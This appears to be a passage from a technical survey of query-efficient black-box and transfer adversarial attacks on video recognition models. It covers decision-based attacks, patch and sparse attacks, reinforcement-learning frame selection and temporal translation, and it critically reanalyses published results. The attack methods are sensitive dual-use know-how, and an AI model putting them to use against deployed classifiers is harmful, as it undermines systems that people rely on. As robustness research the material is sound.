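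Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the random walk with a search over directions, known as Opt-attack. For each direction θ, the attack measures how far the clip can move before its label changes:

$$g(\theta) = \min\Bigl\{\lambda > 0 : F\Bigl(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Bigr) \neq y\Bigr\}$$

Suppose a clip of another class lies at a distance of 100 from the original, and the label changes at 40. The attacker queries the midpoint, 50, and gets a wrong label, so the boundary is closer to the original. A query at 25 returns the correct label, so the boundary is farther out. Four more queries, at 37.5, 43.75, 40.6 and 39.1, place it between 39.1 and 40.6. The label may change more than once along the line between the clips, so Opt-attack first moves outwards in small steps to find the first change before it starts halving the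 interval.

The label jumps at the boundary, but the distance *g* usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. The attacker can therefore estimate its gradient by turning the direction slightly along a random vector *u* and measuring the distance again:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \hat{g}$$

If the boundary is closer in the new direction, the update turns θ towards *u*. Otherwise, it turns θ away from *u*. Cheng and colleagues averaged 20 such estimates per step. Each estimate requires a boundary search, so if a search takes ten queries, a step takes at least 200. The direction also has as many dimensions as the clip, which makes the estimates as noisy as those of score-based attacks.

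On ImageNet pictures, Opt-attack reached an average l2 distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000. A white-box attack reached 1.94. *Sign-OPT* (2019) then cut the number of queries by a factor of five to ten. After changing the direction, it uses one query to check whether the clip is still mislabelled at the old distance. This shows whether the boundary is closer or farther away in the new direction without measuring the new distance.

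### Choosing frames and regions before the search

In their heuristic attack, which appeared at a conference in 2020, Wei, Chen and colleagues applied Opt-attack to video and restricted the perturbation to selected frames and regions. Their attacker also sees the probability of the top label, so the setting is slightly easier than a strictly label-only one. The attack has four steps:

1. Take a video from another class and subtract the original from it. Adding the whole difference to the original would turn it into the other video.
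2. Restore one frame at a time to its clean state and query the model. If the label is still wrong and its probability is high, the attack can probably do without that frame.
3. Go through the frames in that order, starting with the most dispensable, and restore each one permanently if the label stays wrong and the perturbation stays below a set MAP. If it is above that limit, restore the frame only if this makes the perturbation smaller.
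4. Keep only the most eye-catching part of each remaining frame, as judged by a standard saliency detector, and run Opt-attack from there. In untargeted attacks, this restriction comes before the frame search.

The ranking measures how much each frame contributes to the wrong label, which may differ from how much it contributes to the correct label in the clean video. The ranking also depends on which other video the attacker started from. If the attacker sees only labels, all frames that can individually be left out of the attack without making it fail would tie in the ranking.

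A 16-frame clip has 65,535 possible sets of frames, but this procedure tries at most 16 for each starting video. *TenAd* criticises the method for ranking frames individually instead of comparing whole subsets. For example, an attack may be able to leave either of two frames unaltered, but not both.

The table gives the median number of queries for untargeted attacks, with the change from Opt-attack in brackets.

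| Target | Opt-attack | Chosen frames | Chosen frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 17,998 | 16,292 (−9%) | 12,940 (−28%) |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,360 | 14,714 (+19%) | 8,422 (−32%) |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 14,510 | 13,537 (−7%) | 10,616 (−27%) |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 18,655 | 15,370 (−18%) | 13,312 (−29%) |

Wei and colleagues report a cut of more than 28% in the number of queries for both models on both datasets. This holds except for C3D on HMDB-51, where the cut was 26.8%. Most of the saving on C3D came from restricting the regions. On UCF-101, choosing frames saved only about 9% of queries for C3D and increased the number for LRCN.

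The effect was small partly because the attack left few frames unaltered. With frame selection alone, it altered an average of 12.6 of the 16 frames for C3D on UCF-101. In a preliminary test on 30 videos, Wei and colleagues dropped the MAP limit, and the average fell to 2.6 frames. The median number of queries fell by about 11%, from 16,085 to 14,382, but the average change inside the altered frames doubled, from 4.0 to 8.0 grey levels. They kept the limit as a compromise between sparsity and the size of these changes.

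### Why salient regions hindered targeted attacks

Restricting the perturbation to salient regions worked less well when the attacker needed a particular wrong label. Each cell below gives the median number of queries, followed by MAP over the whole clip.

| Target | Opt-attack | Chosen frames | Chosen frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 207,945 / 9.1 | 313,229 / 7.8 | 167,217 / 10.9 |
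| LRCN, UCF-101 | 445,279 / 13.5 | 566,719 / 11.8 | 399,655 / 11.2 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 205,287 / 6.6 | 196,372 / 8.4 | 144,918 / 9.6 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 224,414 / 3.9 | 339,367 / 4.1 | 206,120 / 12.8 |

With both restrictions, MAP was higher than Opt-attack's in three of the four cases, and more than three times as high in one. It was lower for LRCN on UCF-101, but only because the average includes untouched pixels. Inside the altered regions, the changes were larger than Opt-attack's in all four cases.

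Wei and colleagues explain that the salient regions come from the clean video and may contribute little to the target class. Suppose the clean video shows someone applying eye makeup and the attacker wants the label "billiards". An untargeted attack only has to weaken the evidence for makeup, much of which is on the face. A targeted attack has to add evidence for billiards, but it can use only the parts of the billiards video that lie over the face, which may not include the table or the balls. Taking the salient regions from the billiards video instead would test this explanation, but Wei and colleagues did not try it.

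They also suspect that the restricted search gets stuck and stops early. If so, the lower query counts partly reflect attacks that stopped improving while the perturbation was still large. The figures for frame selection alone are easier to interpret. In three of the four cases, it raised the number of queries by 27% to 51%, and the search for frames accounted for much of the total.

### Evolving patches from another video

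An evolutionary search doesn't use gradients. It keeps a set of candidate attacks, combines and randomly alters them, and replaces the worst candidate when a new one is better. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in spatial-temporal differential evolution (STDE), which pastes rectangles from another video over some frames of the original.

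A candidate has five numbers for each frame, four coordinates for the corners of a rectangle and a 1 or 0 for whether the frame gets that rectangle. A 16-frame clip therefore takes 80 numbers, compared with 602,112 pixel values. The search doesn't have to choose colours, because each rectangle shows whatever the other video contains at that position. For a targeted attack, the other video comes from the target class.

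STDE scores a candidate clip *x*′ as follows, and lower is better:

$$\text{score}(x') = \begin{cases} \text{number of replaced pixels} - \lambda \cdot \text{overlap} & \text{if the label is wrong} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a targeted attack, the predicted label must be the one the attacker chose. The overlap is the area shared by rectangles in different frames. Rewarding it keeps the patches in roughly the same place, which Jiang and colleagues say preserves more of the other video's content over time. As in Opt-attack, the attacker supplies the part of the score that varies smoothly and uses the model's predicted label only to accept or reject candidates.

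Each round takes one query. STDE starts with the best candidate and shifts its corners by the difference between two others. If the left edge is at 40 in the best candidate and at 50 and 46 in the other two, the new edge is at 40 + (50 − 46) = 44. A frame stays selected only if the best candidate and at least one of the other two select it, so this step can remove frames but not add them. STDE then moves some corners by a pixel and switches one or two frames on or off at random, to keep the search from settling on a solution too early. Without these random changes, targeted attacks needed patches about 20% larger.

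STDE fooled C3D, TPN and a non-local network, which connects distant frames directly, on every test video. Untargeted attacks on UCF-101 took about 2,600 to 2,700 queries on average. Jiang and colleagues also ran STDE without evolving the choice of frames. This table gives the share of the whole video that the patches covered:

| Network | Untargeted, frames not evolved | Untargeted, frames evolved | Targeted, frames not evolved | Targeted, frames evolved |
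|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 4.19% | 4.06% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| Non-local | 1.12% | 0.70% | 12.0% | 9.33% |
| TPN | 3.47% | 3.64% | 10.9% | 9.41% |

Evolving the frames reduced the area in every targeted attack but made little difference to untargeted attacks on C3D and TPN. It reduced the number of queries by less than 10% throughout. The 2023 results therefore agree with the earlier ones that choosing frames saves few queries when the attacker sees only labels.

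STDE's low query counts are not directly comparable with the heuristic attack's, because STDE replaces pixels outright instead of changing them slightly. On C3D, the patches in targeted attacks covered 18.7% of the video. If half the frames had patches, each patch would cover more than a third of its frame. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that patch attacks are perceptible, but they say that small, sparse patches make STDE imperceptible. As evidence, they report better SSIM and PSNR scores than an earlier attack that disguises its patches as on-screen comments, but they did not test STDE with viewers.

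Targeted STDE results are also debatable evidence of a weakness in the model, because a clip with a large piece of a billiards video pasted over it does show billiards. Jiang and colleagues found that the model's attention moved to the patches, as expected if the model recognises their content. The untargeted attack on the non-local network is better evidence, since it changed the label by covering only 0.7% of the video.

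### Spreading changed pixels over the frames

In the same year, many of the same researchers published *Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Their attack, V-DSA, changes scattered pixels instead of rectangles. It aims to change as few pixels as possible, regardless of how much each one changes.

V-DSA starts with a generator that computes a perturbation for each frame without querying the target, relying on similarities between the features of image and video classifiers. An evolutionary search then improves these perturbations. It uses optical flow to link altered pixels across frames, which leaves fewer positions to search than treating each frame separately. It also changes the pixels in groups, coarsely at first and then more finely.

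V-DSA balances the number of altered pixels across the frames, whereas STDE concentrates its changes in selected frames. Jiang and colleagues give imperceptibility as a reason for both choices. Both choices could be right, since a patch and scattered pixels look different. The two attacks show that spatial sparsity doesn't require temporal sparsity.

*Diffusion Patch Attack With Spatial-Temporal Cross-Evolution for Video Recognition* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) combines an evolutionary search over space and time with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A generator could create the patch textures, whereas STDE has to copy them from an existing video.

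### Returning to small changes in every frame

*Generating Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Video Recognition Models* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent attack, the Dynamic Black-box Algorithm (DBA), which can change every pixel rather than a sparse subset. DBA blends the original with a video of another class and uses binary search to find a blend on the decision boundary. Even small random changes to that blend can flip the label, so each query is informative.

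DBA adds random noise patterns to the blend, one at a time. It gives a pattern a weight of 1 if the predicted label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, then averages the weighted patterns. The average points roughly away from the boundary, into the region where the label is wrong. DBA takes a step in that direction, then moves back towards the original until it reaches the boundary, at a point that should be closer to the original than before. Each noise pattern takes one query, while each random direction in Opt-attack takes a whole boundary search.

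DBA takes large steps at first and shorter ones later. When Jing and colleagues removed this adjustment, the share of videos that reached a mean squared error of 25 or less within 400,000 queries fell from 96% to 6%.

With a limit of 30,000 queries on C3D, DBA reached a mean squared error of 20.8 (a typical change of about 4.6 grey levels per value), compared with 90.1 (about 9.5 grey levels) for STDE. STDE improved faster at first but then levelled off. Jing and colleagues attribute its early lead to its smaller search space and plan to add frame selection to the first stage of DBA.

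The comparison favours DBA because STDE minimises the number of replaced pixels, not the squared error. Jing and colleagues also report a much lower "average occluded area" for DBA, but they define this as the size of the perturbation relative to the distance between the two starting videos. The STDE paper defines it as the share of the video that the patches cover, so an attack that changes nearly every pixel would score close to 100%. Jing and colleagues write that people can easily see STDE's changes, which is plausible for large patches, but they did not test either attack with viewers.

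### Attacking the pose estimator

In some action recognition systems, a pose estimator locates a person's joints in every frame, and a second model identifies the action from how the joints move. In *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, Mroczek and Kepski (2026) attacked the pose estimator and measured the effect on the action classifier, which the attack never queries. They call the attack decision-based because it uses only the estimator's final output, but that output is a set of joint positions, which shows the effect of a small change much better than a single label does.

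It compares the poses before and after the perturbation using object keypoint similarity (OKS):

$$\mathrm{OKS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2 s^2 \kappa_i^2}\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of visible joints, *d*ᵢ is how far joint *i* has moved, *s* is the size of the person, and κᵢ is a tolerance for that type of joint. The score is 1 if nothing moves. A joint that moves by *s*κᵢ contributes 0.61, and one that moves twice as far contributes 0.14.

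For each frame, the attack starts with random noise and repeatedly tries 30 variations of the same size. It keeps the one that lowers OKS most, then adds a small step that changes the size of the perturbation. Ninety per cent of the score comes from comparing the new pose with the clean pose in the same frame, and the rest from comparing it with the previous frame's clean pose. The attack then slightly weakens the finished perturbation and uses it as the starting point for the next frame. This keeps the noise similar over time and is meant to save queries, although the attack can still use up to 902 per frame.

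Mroczek and Kepski tested four pose estimators on sports videos from the Penn Action dataset. The action classifier was trained on other data.

| Pose estimator | Clean accuracy | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.03% | 78.06% | 72.85% |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.52% | 72.38% | 66.30% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.80% | 72.53% | 69.87% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.73% | 65.33% | 57.87% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points. Random noise with the same size limit and number of queries accounted for nearly half the drop for YOLO-Pose S and more than half for YOLO-Pose M, but the noise had little effect on the other two estimators.

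The ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 systems first use a detector to find the person, and much of the damage occurred at that step. With ResNet-50, missed detections rose from an average of 4.9 to 16.3 per video. When the researchers supplied the person's location from the clean frames, the drop in OKS shrank from 0.132 to 0.054.

Mroczek and Kepski describe the perturbations as visually limited, but SSIM was only 0.68 to 0.71. Pixel values could change by at most 10 grey levels, and the PSNR figures imply a typical change of about 8, so most of the picture must have changed by nearly the maximum. Carrying noise over from frame to frame may reduce flicker, but the researchers did not compare the attack with a version that starts afresh on every frame.

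## Learning which frames and regions to attack

The heuristic attack by Wei, Chen and colleagues fixes its choice of frames before the main search begins. In 2020 Yan and colleagues argued that this is too early, because the best frames to change depend on how the attack is going. They describe their attack as the first to apply reinforcement learning to this problem in video. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn high rewards. Later attacks also choose regions within the frames, and some choose again at every step.

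### Why the best frames can change

Suppose frame 3 of a clip has the largest gradient. If an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels, it soon reaches that limit in much of frame 3, and further progress has to come from other frames. The gradients also shift as the perturbation grows, because they depend on the altered clip. The wrong label closest to overtaking the correct one may change too, which may make different frames the most useful to attack.

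The video papers contain little direct evidence of how often this happens. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, using an attack on image classifiers. The attack starts from a misclassified image and restores as many of the original pixel values as it can, while a learned policy decides how many to restore at once and in what order. Large groups work early on, but later they tend to bring back the correct label, so smaller groups work better. The attack did significantly worse when the policy received no information about the attack's progress, or received shuffled information. The best choice therefore depends on how far this attack has got, though the choice is about groups of pixels and not frames.

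### Frame selection as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a problem by its states, actions and rewards. The state is the information available when making a choice, which in most of these attacks is a set of features that a pretrained image network extracts from the frames. The action is a list that marks each frame with a 1 to attack it or a 0 to leave it alone. The reward is a number that the attack computes afterwards, which might rise as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label.

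There are too many such lists to try them all. The agent, which is the part of the program that chooses, is instead a network that gives each frame a probability. The attack draws a list at random from those probabilities, uses it and computes the reward *R*. Yan and colleagues draw five lists for each update and average their effects. Each list pushes the network's parameters θ in the direction

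$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\bigl(\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_{16}\bigr)$$

Here *q*ₜ is the probability the network assigned to the choice made for frame *t*, and *b* is a running average of past rewards. The update makes a list's choices more likely if its reward is above *b* and less likely if its reward is below *b*.

### Learning once per attack

In the 2020 attack, the agent selects frames, and an attack using NES gradient estimates then runs on them until it succeeds or exhausts its queries. Only then does the agent learn anything. For an attack that used *Q* queries, the reward is

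$$R_{attack} = \begin{cases} e^{-\mathrm{MAP}/0.05} & Q \le 15{,}000 \\ 0.999\, e^{-\mathrm{MAP}/0.05} & 15{,}000 < Q < 30{,}000 \\ -1 & Q > 30{,}000 \end{cases}$$

MAP is scaled from 0 to 1 here, so 0.05 is about 13 grey levels. A MAP of 2.4 grey levels gives a reward of 0.83, and a MAP of 4.8 gives 0.69. Two further rewards favour frames that differ from one another and frames that together represent the whole clip.

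This reward is only 0.1% lower for an attack that takes 29,000 queries than for one that takes 15,000, so it does little to train the agent to save queries below the limit. Against C3D on HMDB-51, the attack used an average of 24,949 queries.

Yan and colleagues also tested a version without the attack reward. Its agent trains on unlabelled videos to select a fixed share of the frames, with no feedback from the target model. This tests their argument that frame selection needs such feedback. Each cell gives MAP in grey levels, the average number of queries and the fooling rate for untargeted attacks.

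| Target | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 2.45 / 9,402 / 86% | 3.18 / 8,368 / 83% |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 2.40 / 6,132 / 63% | 2.50 / 4,132 / 68% |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 2.39 / 24,949 / 98% | 2.45 / 10,728 / 94% |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 3.16 / 18,868 / 64% | 1.95 / 10,892 / 68% |

Feedback lowered MAP in three of the four cases, but the version without it used fewer queries in all four and fooled LRCN more often. The researchers tuned the share of selected frames for each case, which also takes queries. Even so, these results only weakly support their argument.

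MAP fell mainly because the agent altered fewer frames. In a test on 20 videos, attacking every frame gave a MAP of 6.50. With the attack reward alone, the agent left 62% of frames clean and MAP fell to 2.37. Yan and colleagues credited this reward with most of the improvement, but leaving that many frames clean would by itself reduce MAP to about 2.45. Dividing MAP by the share of altered frames gives the approximate change within those frames, which was 6.3 grey levels with the attack reward and 7.3 with all three rewards, compared with 6.50 when every frame was attacked. The test didn't include randomly chosen frames for comparison, so it can't show whether the agent's choice of frames mattered.

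Targeted attacks succeeded on 32% to 41% of videos within 60,000 queries. The heuristic attack succeeded on none, but it typically needs well over 60,000 queries for a targeted attack.

### Dropping frames one at a time

*Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021) treats each frame as a separate decision. Its attack, RLSB, starts like the heuristic attack, by replacing parts of the clip with parts of a video from another class. The state is the difference between the two videos in the parts still replaced. An action restores one frame to its original form. The reward is 1 if the label stays wrong. If the correct label returns, the reward is 0 and the process ends. Choosing a frame that is already restored also ends the process, with a reward of −1.

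A saliency detector, not the agent, chooses the regions, as in the heuristic attack. It marks 60% of each frame before frame selection begins, and the attack can change only those parts. RLSB tries 100 starting videos, keeps the one that gives the smallest perturbation and improves it with Sign-OPT, the label-only method that uses one query per direction.

The table gives the average number of queries for untargeted attacks, which stopped once MAP fell to 3.

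| Target | Heuristic attack | Sign-OPT on the whole clip | RLSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 49,649 | 13,306 | 4,173 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,585 | 4,945 | 2,202 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 29,071 | 4,274 | 2,637 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 29,340 | 4,458 | 2,704 |

Much of the gain over the heuristic attack, which uses the older and slower Opt-attack, comes from Sign-OPT. The last two columns are a better test of sparsity, but they still combine the effects of the learned frame selection and the saliency maps.

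The figures exclude the roughly 17,600 queries used to train the agent. Wang and colleagues write that the agent saves that many queries within ten attacks. Based on the queries saved per video compared with Sign-OPT, this would take about two videos for C3D on UCF-101 and eleven for C3D on HMDB-51. An attacker with many videos can ignore the training queries, but one with a single video would use fewer queries without the agent.

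### Two agents that choose at every step

An agent that learns only from finished attacks can need thousands of queries each time it learns. In *Efficient Sparse Attacks on Videos using Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Wei (2021) therefore based the rewards on how much the loss fell and how much the perturbation grew. They reported 65.75% fewer queries than earlier methods in untargeted attacks. Wei, Wang and Yan extended this work in 2023 with AstFocus, in which one agent selects frames and another selects regions at every step of the attack.

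A single step of an untargeted attack goes as follows:

1. The spatial agent picks a patch of 65 by 65 pixels in each frame from a grid of overlapping candidates. Its input includes features of the patch it picked in the previous frame, which helps the patch move smoothly.
2. The temporal agent decides which frames to attack. The attack keeps only the patches in those frames.
3. NES estimates the gradient for the remaining pixels from 60 samples, and a gradient-sign step changes them. Ten patches contain 126,750 values, about a fifth of the 602,112 in a 16-frame clip of 112 by 112 pixels.
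4. The attack queries the model with the altered clip and stops if the label is wrong.
5. Otherwise, both agents receive their rewards and adjust their parameters before the next step.

The reward that the agents share depends on the gap between the correct label's probability and that of the strongest wrong label:

$$V = e^{\,p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{correct}}}, \qquad r = \frac{V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}}}$$

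If the correct label starts with a probability of 0.70 and the strongest wrong label with 0.20, *V* is 0.61. If the step changes these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.26, *V* rises to 0.70 and the reward is 0.15. Computing the reward requires the probability of the second-ranked label, although the paper assumes that the attacker sees only the top label and its probability.

The spatial agent receives an extra reward for choosing patches that contain the outlines of objects. The temporal agent receives one extra reward for choosing frames that represent the whole clip and another for choosing about ten frames. The researchers call ten an upper bound, but their formula gives the highest reward for exactly ten and penalises choosing six as much as choosing fourteen.

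AstFocus can change its choice of frames and regions during the attack, but its agents receive no direct information about the perturbation. The published algorithm extracts frame features once, from the clean clip, so new choices come from random draws and the updates after each reward. The agents also start untrained on every video. Against TSM (the temporal shift module, which shares features between neighbouring frames) on HMDB-51, the attack uses an average of 1,529 queries. At about 60 queries per step, that allows only about 25 updates.

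A test using C3D on 20 HMDB-51 videos, with each attack repeated five times, suggests that the agents learn something useful but learn less from the target model than the design implies.

| Version | Fooling rate | Queries | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip, no agents | 73.3% | 3,662 | 6.37 |
| Random frames and patches | 86.7% | 2,632 | 3.62 |
| Agents with the shared reward only | 76.7% | 3,780 | 3.62 |
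| Object outlines added | 91.7% | 2,690 | 3.58 |
| All rewards | 100% | 2,227 | 3.35 |

Choosing at random gave about half the improvement in fooling rate and most of the reductions in queries and MAP. Agents that learned only from the target's response did worse than random choice, but they beat it once the researchers added rewards that don't depend on the target. The researchers added these rewards one after another, so the table can't show how much each would contribute alone.

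Wei, Wang and Yan also show an example in which the spatial agent selects foreground objects and the temporal agent selects frames where the action changes a lot. They take this as a sign that such frames are sensitive to attack. But the extra rewards favour outlines and representative frames regardless of their effect on the classifier, so the agents might choose them even if other regions and frames were more vulnerable. The patterns of vulnerable frame positions in I3D and SlowFast show that a frame's appearance can be a poor guide to its vulnerability.

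Across four models and three datasets, AstFocus fooled the model on 90% to 100% of videos in untargeted attacks and 74% to 100% in targeted ones. The sparsity of the finished perturbations is harder to judge because the paper's comparison tables do not include the number of altered frames. The attack adds new patches at every step, so the total number of altered frames can be much larger than the number altered in any single step.

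A later attack, *RLVS* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2025), partly returned to choosing frames in advance. It added self-attention to the agent, which lets it compare distant frames directly. The agent learns while the attack tries different starting videos. The selected frames then stay fixed as Sign-OPT refines the perturbation. RLVS needed 37.9% fewer queries on average than Sign-OPT on the whole clip. In a test on 20 videos, the learned selection also beat random selection on every measure, so a fixed set of frames can still work well.

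### Narrowing the region and removing unneeded changes

*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (June 2025), keeps the two agents but drops gradient estimation. The attack adds a ready-made, fixed-strength distortion to the selected patches, which can be Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise or "dead pixels". Some of the same researchers had already built an image attack with selectable distortions, which Sarkar, Babu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*.

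The spatial agent chooses a region in two stages, first picking a large patch and then a smaller one inside it. If each stage had 16 options, the agent could reach 256 places without ever choosing among more than 16 at once. The reward for the large patch favours object outlines, as in AstFocus, while the reward for the small one favours motion, measured with optical flow. The researchers found that using more than three levels added complexity for little benefit.

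Once the classifier gives a wrong label, the attack undoes whatever changes it can while keeping the label wrong, starting with the region where the distortion affects the classifier least. This step can remove early changes that later turned out to be unnecessary. The researchers write that it reduced the distortion by a significant margin, but they don't report results without it.

### Comparing the attacks

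These results from the 2025 paper are for untargeted attacks on two of its eight combinations of model and dataset. The last three rows show the new attack.

| Attack | TSM, HMDB-51: MAP | Queries | Success | C3D, UCF-101: MAP | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | 6.361 | 1,818 | 92% | 6.800 | 4,890 | 75% |
| Heuristic attack | 5.043 | 10,385 | 58% | 6.295 | 14,160 | 30% |
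| Yan and colleagues | 3.334 | 6,244 | 62% | 3.009 | 9,507 | 42% |
| Motion-excited sampler | 7.229 | 3,911 | 90% | 6.153 | 8,132 | 62% |
| GEO-TRAP | 5.919 | 3,164 | 92% | 5.877 | 7,045 | 75% |
| RLSB | 5.323 | 5,950 | 82% | 5.326 | 6,568 | 68% |
| AstFocus | 3.411 | 1,529 | 100% | 4.015 | 4,224 | 90% |
| Blur | 0.835 | 921 | 83% | 2.258 | 1,783 | 90% |
| Dead pixels | 1.824 | 600 | 90% | 6.351 | 2,602 | 81% |
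| Gaussian noise | 1.016 | 802 | 88% | 5.661 | 2,829 | 96% |

Against TSM, all three distortions used fewer queries than AstFocus and had a much lower MAP. However, they failed on 10% to 17% of videos, while AstFocus fooled the model every time. Of the three, dead pixels succeeded most often and used the fewest queries, but had the highest MAP. Blur had the lowest MAP and the lowest success rate.

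Ramesh Babu and colleagues claim an advantage in success rate, queries and MAP. Across all eight combinations, there are 24 comparisons between one of their distortions and AstFocus. Their attack had a lower MAP in 22 and used fewer queries in 22, but it had a higher success rate in only eight. Several results run against the general pattern:

- On C3D with UCF-101, MAP was 6.351 for dead pixels and 5.661 for Gaussian noise, both higher than the 4.015 for AstFocus.
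- Blur took 8,710 queries against C3D on HMDB-51, where AstFocus took 3,628. On TSN with UCF-101, it took 3,243, compared with 2,015.
- The three MAP values for C3D on HMDB-51 are 0.835, 1.824 and 1.016, exactly the same as those for TSM. This is probably a copying error, so three of the 22 favourable MAP comparisons are unreliable.

The older attacks' results are identical to those Wei, Wang and Yan published in 2023. The 2023 tests used 50 videos from HMDB-51 and 100 from UCF-101, with a limit of 15,000 queries. The 2025 experiments used a different selection of videos and a limit of 10,000. The higher 2023 limit explains how the heuristic attack could average 14,160 queries in a table whose stated limit is 10,000.

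The query averages probably don't count failures in the same way either. Blur failed on 17% of the TSM videos. If each failure had used all 10,000 queries, failures alone would have brought the average to at least 1,700, but the reported average is 921. The new averages must therefore leave out failures or include failures that stopped early, whereas the 2023 averages count failed attacks. If V-BAD's failures each used the full 15,000 queries, its successful attacks on TSM averaged about 670, which is fewer than for blur or Gaussian noise and close to the 600 for dead pixels. AstFocus also learns within the queries it counts, while the 2025 agents train on a separate set of videos.

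An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the test setup. Yan and colleagues' attack fooled C3D on 86% of UCF-101 videos in their own test, but on 42% in the 2023 comparison, which halved the query limit. The 2025 paper also lists this line of work in a separate row, with a success rate of 63%. The MAP and query count in that row match those of the original attack, but 63% was the original attack's share of clean frames.

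The paper's claim that larger patches raise MAP and reduce queries has a similar problem. Patches of 13 by 13 pixels gave a higher MAP than patches of 5 by 5 in all eight cases, but they took more queries in four of them. Against C3D on HMDB-51, the larger patches took 3,136 queries, compared with 851 for the smaller ones.

### What the rewards measure

These rewards measure the classifier's response, the number of frames, the size of the perturbation, or features of the clean video such as outlines and motion. None of them includes a viewer's judgement. MAP, used in the 2020 attack, is the closest to a measure of visibility, and it falls when more frames stay clean. AstFocus has no reward for keeping the pixel changes small.

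The papers still claim that their changes are hard to see. Wang and colleagues call MAP a "perceptibility score", and Song and colleagues write that a lower MAP makes changes harder for people to detect. The abstract of the June 2025 paper calls the attack "visually imperceptible", and its visual evidence consists of sample frames. Wei, Wang and Yan add SSIM and a measure of blur, but only for frames from example videos.

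MAP is an especially poor guide to how visible dead pixels are. Their MAP against TSM was 1.824, which could result from changing only about 1.4% of the video's values by 128 grey levels each. Scattered specks like these could be easy to see.

Some of the rewards may even make the changes more noticeable. Outlines and motion draw the perturbation towards moving objects in the foreground, where people are likely to look. Wang and colleagues justify their saliency maps partly by human vision, so RLSB deliberately changes the parts of a frame that attract attention. Texture and movement can also hide small changes, so the perturbation could end up either more or less noticeable overall. The removal step in the 2025 attack doesn't resolve this, because it keeps a conspicuous patch if removing that patch would restore the correct label.

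## Attacks computed on one model and used on another

A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one model and uses it on another, without querying the target. Perturbations computed on one video model often have little effect on another. Li, Ni and Pang, in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025), ran PGD on a non-local network with a limit of 16 grey levels. The perturbations fooled that network on 92% of UCF-101 videos, but fooled a SlowFast network on only 12% and a temporal pyramid network (TPN) on 9%.

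### Why a perturbation fits only one model

In 2022, Wei, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, traced this failure to the frames that each model relies on. They compared six networks: a non-local network, SlowFast and TPN, each in a 50-layer and a 101-layer version. For 400 Kinetics-400 clips, they blanked one frame at a time and ranked the frames by how much the loss rose. They then compared the rankings from each pair of models using Spearman's correlation:

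$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j} d_j^2}{T(T^2-1)}$$

Here *d*ⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of frame *j*, and *T* is the number of frames. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The average between different architectures was only 0.06 to 0.13.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Two versions of the same architecture also agreed poorly (0.19 to 0.28), perhaps because blanking one frame in 32 often hardly changes the loss. When the researchers ranked frames with a gradient-based attention map instead, versions of the same architecture agreed much better (0.41 to 0.74), but different architectures still did not (−0.02 to 0.24). In the single-frame tests described earlier, I3D and SlowFast were also weakest at different positions, so a perturbation that relies on one model's weak positions largely misses the other's.

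Wei and colleagues found that perturbations computed with ten gradient steps transferred to other models much less well than those computed with one, because each step fits the perturbation more closely to the model that supplies the gradients.

### Averaging over shifted copies of the clip

Their remedy, temporal translation, computes the gradient on several copies of the clip, each shifted by a different number of frames. Frames that run off one end reappear at the other. The attack then shifts the gradients back into line and averages them:

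$$g = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i \, S_{-i}\bigl(\nabla J(S_i(x+E),\, y)\bigr)$$

*S*ᵢ shifts a clip by *i* frames, *E* is the perturbation, and the weights *w*ᵢ are largest for small shifts. With *L* = 7, each frame's gradient is an average over 15 positions. A frame that falls on a vulnerable position in one copy falls on a less vulnerable one in the next, so the averaged gradient depends less on which positions are vulnerable in the substitute model. Li, Neupane and colleagues had already trained perturbations on rotated sequences in 2019, but to handle an unknown starting frame rather than an unknown model.

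Temporal translation reached an average fooling rate of 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101. Adding it to a ten-step attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised the Kinetics-400 rate from 40.6% to 63.5%. In a ten-step test, small frame shifts gave a fooling rate of 43.4%, compared with 23.3% for moving frames to random positions.

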